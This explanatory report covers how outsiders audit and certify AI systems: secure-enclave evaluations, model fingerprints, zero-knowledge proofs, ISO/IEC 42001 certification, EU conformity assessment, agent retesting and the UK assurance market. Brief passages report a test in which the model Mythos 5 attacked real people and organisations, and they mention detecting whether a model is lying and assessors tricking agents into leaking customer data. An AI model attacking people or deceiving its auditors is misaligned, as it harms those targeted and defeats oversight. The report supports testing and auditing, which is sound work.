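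*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One side rents the enclave but gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off. Both sides check the signed statement. The company then uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads her questions. Each side reviews the other's code with any secret parts blanked out, and the software checks that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data elsewhere. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

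*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a 2024 rehearsal by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of real secrets, the participants used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The exercise took 28 minutes. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

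A test with real secrets followed two years later. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. Brundage's auditing institute, AVERI, used questions from the industry body MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

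The technical report is more cautious. An enclave protects the data inside it as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the attestation. Some of its code also used proprietary components that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict. AVERI knew about these limits when it went ahead with the test. The questions were far better protected than in an ordinary test, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

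Encryption slows the chips by less than 5 per cent, according to Nvidia, their maker. Applying it to the largest models is a harder problem, because they need many graphics chips and the pilot ran on only one. The paper on the 2024 rehearsal warns that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

### Showing that the audited model is the deployed one

A company could let an auditor test one model and then sell a cheaper one. A cryptographic commitment makes the switch detectable. Before the audit, the company publishes a short fingerprint that it can calculate only from the exact model being audited.

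Suppose a triage model has three weights, 4, 7 and 2. A crude fingerprint multiplies them by 1, 10 and 100, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97. That gives 4 + 70 + 200 = 274, with a remainder of 80. The vendor publishes 80. The auditor confirms that the model she is testing also gives 80 and puts the number in her report. If the vendor later installs a model with weights 4, 6 and 2, the fingerprint becomes 70, which doesn't match the report.

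This fingerprint is too easy to forge, because a model with weights 1, 7 and 3 also gives 80. Real systems use hash functions, which often have 2²⁵⁶ possible results and which cryptographers design so that finding another model with the same fingerprint is not feasible.

The hospital can't calculate a fingerprint for a model on the vendor's server, but an enclave can. The hospital sends it a random number, which stops the vendor from replaying an old answer. The chip takes the fingerprint of everything it has loaded and signs it together with that number, using a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches the one in the audit report, the hospital is using the audited model. Microsoft already offers a service of this kind. Its published policy names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing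 instructions it receives, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Covering the instructions is useful because a vendor can use them to change a model's behaviour a great deal without touching its weights.

All of this relies on the chip maker, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges of its own scheme for running safety tests in enclaves.

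### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning anything else, and it doesn't require a trusted chip. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint answered 90 per cent of a specific set of 500 questions correctly, while keeping the weights private.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a company can prove a claim about its model's calculation. The company rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and commits to all the numbers in them. It then has to answer random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if its claim were false. One common technique checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

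A company that knows the test questions before it commits to a model can train on them and then truthfully prove an excellent score. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses this by letting the auditor choose the test text after the company has committed to its weights. Proofs can also reveal a model's design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof's equations usually follow the model's architecture, so anyone checking the proof can see it.

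Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. In late 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model (a token is a word or part of a word). That estimate assumed a new proof for each token, but newer systems prove a whole answer at once. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware. For smaller models of other kinds, *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness measure from the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves that a response came from the model a company had committed to.

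| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairZK* | A fairness measure | 47 million | 343 seconds | Not for language models |
| Song | Origin of a response | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Checks only a sample of the calculation |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Adds up separately timed steps |
| *Sable* | Correct calculation | 32 billion | About 15–24 milliseconds a token | Not zero-knowledge |

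Xia and colleagues also list one vendor's report of proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second. Even so, FlashProve's developers report that proving a calculation takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt, and Song knows of no more efficient full system. A company could use such proofs for an audit of a few hundred questions, but hardly for every customer's request.

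Song reduces the cost by checking random samples. If a company fakes a share *σ* of the calculation and the checker examines *k* random pieces, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*

Ten checks would catch a company 99.9 per cent of the time if it faked half the work, but only 40 per cent of the time if it faked 5 per cent. At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, over six times as many.

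Weaker methods take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in under 6 milliseconds, where zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce its proof. But the method relies on different models leaving distinguishable traces, and it reveals some of the weights. An auditor who already has white-box access in a clean room can more simply rerun a sample of customers' requests on the audited model, with the same random settings, and compare the answers.

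### Noticing what is missing

A proof covers only the model that the company chose to submit, and a clean room contains only the files that the company put there. If the company picks which logs to hand over, a large sample is no better than a small one. The auditor should choose logs at random from a complete list and needs a way to check that the list is complete.

An auditor could check whether a company's logs are complete by opening ordinary customer accounts before the audit, sending 100 requests and later asking for the logs of those days. If the company had deleted a random 5 per cent of its logs, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of her requests was missing. This wouldn't catch a company that deleted only embarrassing records, unless some of her requests had produced such records. Companies could also publish a fingerprint of each day's logs, which would make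 later deletions detectable.

Computing power is harder to hide than a file. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Its records show 12 million hours of training, 6 million serving customers and 1.5 million idle or under repair, which leaves 2.1 million unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained hours amount to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so this is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. The gap might only reflect bad record-keeping, and a dishonest company could avoid leaving a gap by labeling a secret training run as customer service. The auditor would therefore need to check a sample of the jobs as well as the totals.

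Employees can tell an auditor where to look. To hear from them, she needs a contact channel that the company doesn't run and a contract promising that confidentiality agreements won't stop them from talking to her. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, so she should use it to decide which records to request, not as a finding.

Financial auditors follow established rules when a company refuses them evidence. They first try to get it elsewhere, for instance by writing to the company's bank. If that fails and the gap could matter, they qualify their opinion, meaning they accept the accounts except for the part they couldn't check. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion or resign. These outcomes alarm investors, so companies have a strong reason to cooperate. By contrast, a company in METR's spring pilot could leave silently at any point before it approved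 the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

### Testing without a contract

Researchers can also test a product without asking the company, but they take a legal risk. A vendor's terms may forbid automated queries or attempts to get around safeguards, and the vendor can close a researcher's account or sue. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a study of whether a hiring tool is biased may not count as security research.

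A safe harbour is a promise, by law or by the company, not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided the researchers follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which a test harms someone and nobody has to pay for it. That is a real danger. In the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, the model attacked real people and organisations.

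Safe harbours would protect researchers but give them no more access than a customer has. That access should be enough to measure a hiring tool's bias, based on evidence from Goyal and colleagues, if the vendor also lets researchers send plenty of queries. Researchers would probably still need the company to give them access to a model's internals to find out whether it is lying.

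## How certification and accreditation work

A hospital that lacks the access and staff to check a triage tool can look for a certificate instead. The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined and whether anyone checked the certifier.

### From standard to accreditor

A standards body writes the requirements, a certification body audits a company against them and issues the certificate, and an accreditor checks the certification body.

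The main AI standard in this system is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) gave its first accreditation for the standard to the certifier BSI. BSI announced this in November 2025, when it also held a Dutch accreditation (BSI, 2025), and added an American one the following March (BSI, 2026). BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so it can sell a company the standard and then certify the company against it.

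A firm without accreditation can still sell certificates in most markets, so a hospital should check that a certificate names an accreditor as well as a certifier. It can also ask an accredited certifier whether a certificate is still valid, and the certifier has to answer except in rare cases, such as when security is at stake.

ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific requirements for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, appeared only in July 2025. Anthropic had obtained its 42001 certificate that January, before those requirements were final. CDEI had warned in 2023 that voluntary schemes might be premature while so many standards were unfinished.

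### Management systems, products and people

A certifier can examine how a company works, what it sells or what a person knows.

| Object | In the hospital case | What the certificate supports | General rules for the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | How the vendor makes decisions, tests its tool and corrects faults | The vendor has the procedures that the standard requires, and follows them | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
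| Product | Version 3.1 of the triage tool | That version met stated requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Person | The assessor whom the hospital hires | She has shown the required knowledge and skills | ISO/IEC 17024 |

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover management systems. People often mistake such certificates for product certificates, according to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, auditors and company staff that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute set up with two partners. The group wanted certifiers to develop joint certification, in which they would examine a particular product together with the management system behind it. It reasoned that a product test shows how a system performs in a specific use, while good management matters most for faults that nobody has yet thought to test for.

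According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), a certifier can now use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of a product certification scheme to avoid repeating work. Someone still has to write requirements for each type of product, because a requirement for triage tools would be of little use for chatbots.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that a company uses to reach its goals. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, the triage vendor's managers must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. The vendor must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose measures to deal with those risks, and make sure its staff are competent. It must then monitor the results, audit itself, report to its managers and correct what goes wrong. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, a guide to the standard,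 lists the records the vendor should expect to keep, including risk and impact assessments, evidence of staff competence and logs of the system in operation.

An annex to ISO 42001 contains 38 controls, or specific safeguards, grouped under nine objectives, according to *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* by the software company CyberSaint. A company seeking certification lists the controls it has chosen, and its reasons for leaving out the others, in a statement of applicability. For example, a vendor that builds everything itself might leave out the controls on suppliers.

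The standard doesn't set a minimum detection rate for triage tools or any other product. Suppose one vendor aims to catch 80 per cent of urgent patients and another aims for 95. Both could be certified, because the auditor checks whether each has met its own objectives. The vendor with the lower target would have to justify it in its risk assessment, and a good auditor would question it, but she would have no required minimum to enforce.

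The Toronto group thought this gap was too important for standards committees to fill. Early drafts of AI management standards deliberately left "responsible" development undefined, while another approach defined it in detail, but in ways that governments or the public might not want. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, had catalogued more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI. The Toronto group wanted governments to set the objectives, because they have a democratic mandate, and certifiers to check whether companies meet them. It also objected that companies were already basing assessments on guidance such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, whose requirements may be much less thorough than those of a document written for that purpose.

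### The audit and the next three years

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the form that India's accreditor, NABCB, uses to check certifiers' paperwork, and it lists many of the certifiers' obligations. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training and recent practice under supervision. The team must collectively understand machine learning, bias and the client's industry. An auditor may have to judge how a company tests a frontier model, and one year of AI work is not long preparation for that, so a lot depends on the rest of the team. Until 2027, a lead auditor can substitute three information-security audits for the three AI audits otherwise required.

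The certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. Its auditors can point out a fault but can't recommend a particular fix, because they would then be assessing their own advice at the next visit.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do a proper audit without it, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the certifier to judge what a proper audit requires. An audit of procedures requires much less access than a search for hidden behaviour in a model.

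The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the vendor's documents to see whether it has designed a suitable system and is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, she checks whether staff follow that system. Suppose the vendor's policy requires testing each version on patients over eighty, but it released one without that test. The auditor would record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a particular requirement, and include the evidence.

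The vendor has to correct any major nonconformity before it can get a certificate. If the certifier can't verify the correction within six months, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the vendor only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years. At least once a year, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit, when it looks at part of the system along with complaints, recent changes and the company's own audits. In the third year, it does a fuller audit to decide whether to renew the certificate. If a company refuses these visits or seriously fails to meet the standard, the certifier suspends its certificate, and withdraws it if the company doesn't resolve the problem in time.

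The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* estimates that a surveillance audit takes two to five days or more, a third of the time for the initial audit. That implies roughly six to 15 days for the initial audit and about 10 to 25 days of auditing in total before the first certificate is renewed. Certifiers adjust the time for risk and complexity. Ireland's NSAI, for instance, scores factors such as sensitive uses and reliance on other companies, then adds or subtracts a percentage. Even so, many companies would get less scrutiny than in the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, which takes at least a few weeks and includes tests of the model.

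### What the certificate tells a buyer

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lists the company's name and location, the activities and sites covered, the edition of the standard, the version of the statement of applicability, the relevant dates and the certifier. From this, the hospital can conclude that the certifier examined a sample of the vendor's procedures and records and found that they met the standard within the stated scope.

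The hospital can't conclude that the tool catches any particular share of urgent patients, that it works equally well for patients over eighty, or that the vendor has fixed every fault it knows about. The certifier didn't have to run the tool. The certificate also doesn't show that the vendor obeys the law, because under the rules a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit. BSI tells customers that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

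Many buyers will see the badge and never read the certificate. Anthropic titled its announcement "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI", which a hurried reader could take as a judgment of its models. The certificate doesn't conflict with METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could rule out misalignment, because METR was considering a different question. The software company ServiceNow's announcement referred to customers "using certified AI services", which comes close to implying that the certifier had approved the services themselves. The announcement gave the certificate's scope in a footnote.

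The rules bar a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product or letting anyone think that the certifier approved one. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certifiers must act on misleading claims, if necessary by withdrawing the certificate. These rules would be more effective if certifiers enforced them against marketing as well as packaging, because AI is rarely sold in physical packaging.

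A more difficult objection is that AI systems change after the audit. The Toronto group gave several reasons why they fit badly into ordinary certification. Developers update their software gradually and may not be able to reproduce an old version. A system can stop working as intended when the data it encounters changes. A company may also build its product on someone else's model, which makes it hard for the certifier to trace the source of a fault. The group suggested that, for now, certifiers examine processes, impact assessments and the treatment of risks, and continue to monitor the systems.

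A management-system certificate can remain valid when the vendor changes its model because it covers how the vendor makes changes, but for the same reason it provides less information about the new model. Clients must tell the certifier without delay about matters that could affect their compliance, such as a change of ownership or a major change to their procedures, and the certifier can then audit at short notice. Retraining the triage tool is not among the examples in the rules. If the vendor followed its usual procedure, it could probably release a much worse version without triggering an audit.

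A product certificate could instead name the tested version and lapse after a material change, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit conclusions. The hospital could then check whether it was using the certified version.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment must show that the system meets legal requirements in areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Who does the assessment depends on the type of system.

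| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people at a distance | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or official substitutes; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices and lifts | A notified body, as part of that assessment | August 2, 2028 |

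A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU country has vetted and reported to the European Commission. For a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. It can inspect the training and test data, but it can inspect the model's parameters only if it has no other adequate way to check compliance. Its certificates for listed uses last up to four years.

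A provider that assesses itself checks its quality-management system and documents against the act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. A CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore usually mean that the vendor checked its own work, although many employers may assume somebody else did. Authorities can inspect the system later and punish false claims.

The EU AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, but it lets providers assess these systems themselves. However, a tool that ranks patients by urgency probably also counts as a medical device, and EU medical-device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs treatment decisions. The provider would then need an outside assessment anyway.

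Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider then doesn't have to work out for itself what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means. A provider of a biometric system that follows harmonised standards also may not need a notified body.

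ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring this presumption, as CyberSaint points out. European standards bodies have adopted its text as a European standard (the Slovenian edition, for example, is SIST (2026), *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001*), but a European standard becomes a harmonised one for the act only when the Commission lists it. The European committees drafted a separate quality-management standard for the act. That standard addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights as well as how well a company is run.

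The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. The delay spares providers from complying without agreed technical methods, but people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait longer for the act's protections.

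Once the duties apply, a provider that substantially modifies a system will have to assess it again. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment. This rule is more precise than the ISO rules because it concerns the system itself, but it gives providers a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as the assessor will allow.

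### Retesting agents every quarter

Another way to deal with AI systems that change is to test them more often. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also helps to insure agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review the controls of the company seeking certification and test the agent itself, for instance by trying to trick it into revealing customers' data. To keep its certificate, the company must have the agent retested at least every three months.

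If an update introduced a fault at a random point in the year, an average of six months would pass before the next annual test, or about six weeks before the next quarterly one. But a vendor that updates its agent every week would still release about a dozen versions between quarterly tests, so customers would also need to know whether a large change triggers an extra test.

In 2026 the scheme was paired with SOC 2, an examination in which an accountancy firm reports on how a service company protects its customers' data. SOC 2 produces an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers whether the company had designed suitable controls by a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

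Papakonstantinou and colleagues use SOC 2 to show how a voluntary scheme can become nearly compulsory. Large customers began to demand the report from their suppliers, and adoption spread without a law requiring it. By joining SOC 2, AIUC-1 could reach buyers who already ask for security reports, and a company could reuse some of the same evidence, such as records of who has access to its systems. However, a SOC 2 audit can establish that only authorised staff can change a refund agent's settings, while checking that the agent refunds the right customers requires testing the agent itself.

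### Singapore's testing-based approach

Singapore has put more effort into testing than into certificates. Its government introduced the AI Verify testing software in 2022 and made it open source the next year. A company answers questions about its processes and runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and how well the system's outputs can be explained. The software produces a report that the company can show to customers. The original tests were for systems that classify things or predict numbers, which would suit a simple triage tool. A separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests large language models.

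AI Verify is software that a company can use to test an AI system on its own computers, without giving anyone its data or model. It doesn't set ethical standards or certify that a system is safe. Testing this way is cheap, but a buyer has to trust the company to have chosen suitable data and reported all of the results. An outside tester can use the same software, and a buyer should insist on one for an important purchase.

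In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair tested a real application. The organisers afterwards recommended first deciding which failures matter in the particular use, and warned that suitable test data might not already exist. They also recommended testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent testing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

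A hospital choosing between two tools would find the report of such a test more useful than a 42001 certificate, provided both vendors ran the same test. The certificate would be better evidence of whether a vendor is likely to notice and fix a fault next year. A test report also needs a more expert reader, because its results are not reduced to a pass or a fail.

### Certifying outcomes

Good procedures and good test results don't guarantee that patients benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, distinguish a system's outputs, such as test scores, from its outcomes, which are its effects on people in actual use. They point out that a company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, pass the EU's high-risk assessment and follow the American risk framework, and still sell a product with no measurable benefit to anyone. None of the ten governance instruments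 they compared requires evidence of benefit.

One proposal is for a certificate with several tiers. Every tier would require sound governance and acceptable risks, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that the AI system helps people. The idea of ranking evidence comes from medicine, where a randomised trial counts for more than an expert's opinion. The tiers resemble those of LEED, an American rating system in which a building can earn a certificate without doing well on every measure. Certifiers would examine the system as people use it, including the staff and procedures around it, and would continue to do so after release. The results would have to be comparable so that buyers could rank systems.

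The proposal addresses a real weakness in process certification, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that nobody has mature, widely used measures of benefit. They argue that the scheme is still feasible because AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs, incident records and governance documents. But most of that evidence concerns procedures, outputs or harm. It would support the lowest tier, but not the claim about benefit that makes the scheme new.

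Some outcomes are much easier to measure than others. Suppose a hospital has 40,000 emergency visits a year, 2,000 of them urgent, and switches the triage tool on and off in alternate weeks. The hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| Outcome among urgent patients | Without the tool | With the tool | Urgent patients needed | Time needed |
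|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor (standard deviation 10 minutes) | 14 minutes | 12 minutes | About 800 | 5 months |
| Deaths within 30 days | 12% | 10% | About 7,700 | Almost 4 years |

The hospital could measure waiting times before its managers had to renew the contract. Finding out whether the tool saved lives would take longer than the three years a 42001 certificate lasts, and by then the vendor would be many versions past the one tested. Ten hospitals could pool their results and find out in five months, but only if they all used the tool in much the same way.

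A certifier would therefore often have to rely on a quicker measure in place of the result people care about. Shorter waits for urgent patients probably save some lives, but in other uses the link between the measure and the result is weaker. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that the time people spent on social media was a poor guide to whether it was good for them. An AI companion would raise the same problem, since lonely users might talk to it for hours without becoming less lonely.

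The people affected may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Hospital managers might value shorter queues, while patients might care more about whether a nurse has time to listen. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define the measures. That seems right, but two hospitals that consulted their patients could end up with different definitions, which would make their results harder for a buyer to compare.

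Outcomes also depend on the customer as much as on the vendor. A tool that correctly ranks a patient first won't shorten her wait if no doctor is free. Certifiers could address this by stating which hospitals, patients and version of the tool each result applies to, as they already state the scope of a management system. A hospital with fewer doctors than those tested would still have to measure its own waiting times.

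## Who buys and sells AI assurance

A hospital that wants an outsider to check a triage tool can choose among several kinds of supplier, though some would decline the job.

| Supplier | What it offers | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accountancy and consulting firms | Reviews of governance and controls, SOC 2 reports, advice | Deep knowledge of machine learning or of emergency medicine |
| Testing laboratories and certification bodies | Measurements by a stated method, certificates | Agreed test methods for most AI products |
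| Specialist start-ups | Bias tests, simulated attacks, monitoring software | Staff, money and a name that buyers recognise |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Tests of frontier models, often published | Time for ordinary products, and any right of access |
| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Tests of frontier models on the state's behalf, new test methods | A remit to check what a hospital buys |

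These suppliers also hire each other. When the British police wanted independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, they went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. NPL subcontracted a private company, according to *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026).

AI developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain, according to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the government's first study of the market. The table omits them because they are not independent. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

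### Counting the firms

DSIT counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in Britain. These are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that adopted AI and do the work in-house. Almost half are AI developers or adopters. The count excludes non-profits and universities because they don't provide commercial services, so an evaluator like METR would not appear in it. DSIT's September 2025 roadmap cites both the 524 firms and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining the difference.

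The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that these firms' gross value added was £1.01 billion in 2024, of which the specialists contributed £0.36 billion. Gross value added is what a firm produces minus what it buys from other firms, or roughly its wages plus its profits. It is not the same as sales, although *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes the £1.01 billion as revenue.

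The study also estimated that 12,572 people work in AI assurance, 96 per cent of them at developers and specialists. That leaves about 500 people at the other 215 firms, an average of between two and three per firm. If the estimate is right, the accountants and consultants had barely begun AI assurance work by 2024.

Counting such firms is difficult because AI has no industry code of its own in official statistics. For an earlier study of the whole AI sector, researchers used language models to search websites, news and official sources for companies, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex*. DSIT compares its 84 specialists with 17 in a 2023 study and concludes that the market has grown significantly. It probably has, but a different search method may explain some of the increase. The count also depends on the definition used. The UK government's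 *AI and software cyber security market analysis* looked only for firms that secure AI systems and found 66, of which 14 were specialists. Some of DSIT's estimates are wide ranges, such as 47 to 69 per cent for the share of assurance suppliers in London.

### Two forecasts for 2035

The 2024 study projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that this assumes the market keeps growing at a similar rate to the previous five years, even if many of the obstacles to growth remain. Ten months later, DSIT's roadmap gave a figure of over £18.8 billion for the same year, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". This higher figure describes what might happen if the government's policy succeeds, and the roadmap gives no method for it.

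People who quote the forecasts tend to leave out these conditions. A ministerial statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), said the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a maximum, whereas the roadmap's foreword presents it as a minimum. A 2026 government announcement gives the £18.8 billion figure and also quotes a techUK director who expects the market to grow six-fold, to about £6 billion. Both figures in the announcement depend on removing barriers.

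To grow from £1.01 billion to the lower forecast, the market would have to expand by about 18.5 per cent a year for 11 years. The higher forecast would require about 30 per cent a year. At 12 per cent the market would reach only £3.5 billion in that time, and at 25 per cent nearly £12 billion. Nobody can tell from five years of growth in a very young industry which of these rates will last.

The higher figure, £18.8 billion, is also hard to reconcile with the size of the industry that assurance is supposed to check. The whole British AI sector added £11.8 billion to the economy in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. If assurance kept its present size relative to that sector, a market of £18.8 billion would need an AI sector of about £220 billion. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had earlier publicised an even bolder estimate of more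 than £18 billion a year for Britain by 2030. The £6.53 billion figure is a reasonable guess at where the trend leads, but the £18.8 billion figure is better read as an ambition.

### Buyers who insist on it

A large customer can create demand for assurance by refusing to buy without it. The vendor then pays for one assessment and can show it to other customers. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well, includes an example. A multinational consulting firm asked a smaller company to go through a very intensive certification process. Afterwards, the company could also do business with many of the consulting firm's competitors.

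Public bodies provide the clearest evidence of purchases. Karner and colleagues interviewed officials and suppliers in defence, national security and policing in 2025. Public bodies in these fields buy outside assurance because they are short of skills and resources, want independent tests, need to check AI vendors' claims, and sometimes expect to pay less. Several interviewees called outside suppliers "critical" to defence. National security organisations, which adopted AI before much of an assurance market existed, built their own teams and still do most of their assurance themselves.

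The government is also paying companies to develop new tests. On August 31, 2026, it opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and try out British AI, and one of them concerns security testing for AI agents. The four competitions may not use all the money (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*).

Public bodies can be hard to sell AI assurance to, even when they want it. Karner and colleagues found that confusion about what suppliers offer, lack of funds and slow procurement all hold back demand. Secrecy is also a problem, because a police force that can't describe its needs openly tends to go back to the few companies that already have clearance.

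### Insurers

An insurer can encourage assurance by charging less for a system that has passed an assessment. Suppose a hospital with a safe triage tool has a 1 per cent chance each year of a £2 million claim, and a hospital with an unsafe tool has a 5 per cent chance. If half of all tools are unsafe and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge at least £60,000 a year to cover expected claims. If the tool then passes a test that 95 per cent of safe tools and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass, the expected cost falls to about £34,000, so the pass is worth up to £26,000 a year to the hospital. That wouldn't pay for even the cheapest audit of a frontier developer, but a vendor with 20 such customers could spend half a million pounds a year on assurance and their savings would cover it.

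Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One reason for caution is that many AI losses may occur at once. If 1,000 hospitals with the same insurer use the same model and an update breaks it, the insurer could face 1,000 claims in a week. An audit makes such a failure less likely but does not reduce the insurer's losses if one happens. An exclusion gives a company a reason to buy an audit only if passing the audit restores the cover.

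Some insurers make an assessment a condition of cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines each system before covering it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The company behind the AIUC-1 standard also combines testing with insurance. These examples don't show how many companies have bought an assessment in order to get insurance. The trade body techUK claims in *One year on* (2026) that insurers now consider assurance, but it gives no figures, and its members would benefit if insurers did so.

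### Investors and courts

An investor in a company that sells a triage tool could lose her money if the tool fails badly, so she has a reason to ask for an assessment before she invests. She can also make one a condition of the next funding round. techUK makes a similar claim about investors but gives no figures for it. Few of the venture-capital practitioners in Reframe Venture's survey felt able to assess AI risk. Investors who cannot assess the risk themselves have the most to gain from an outside report, though they may also find it hardest to judge the report's quality.

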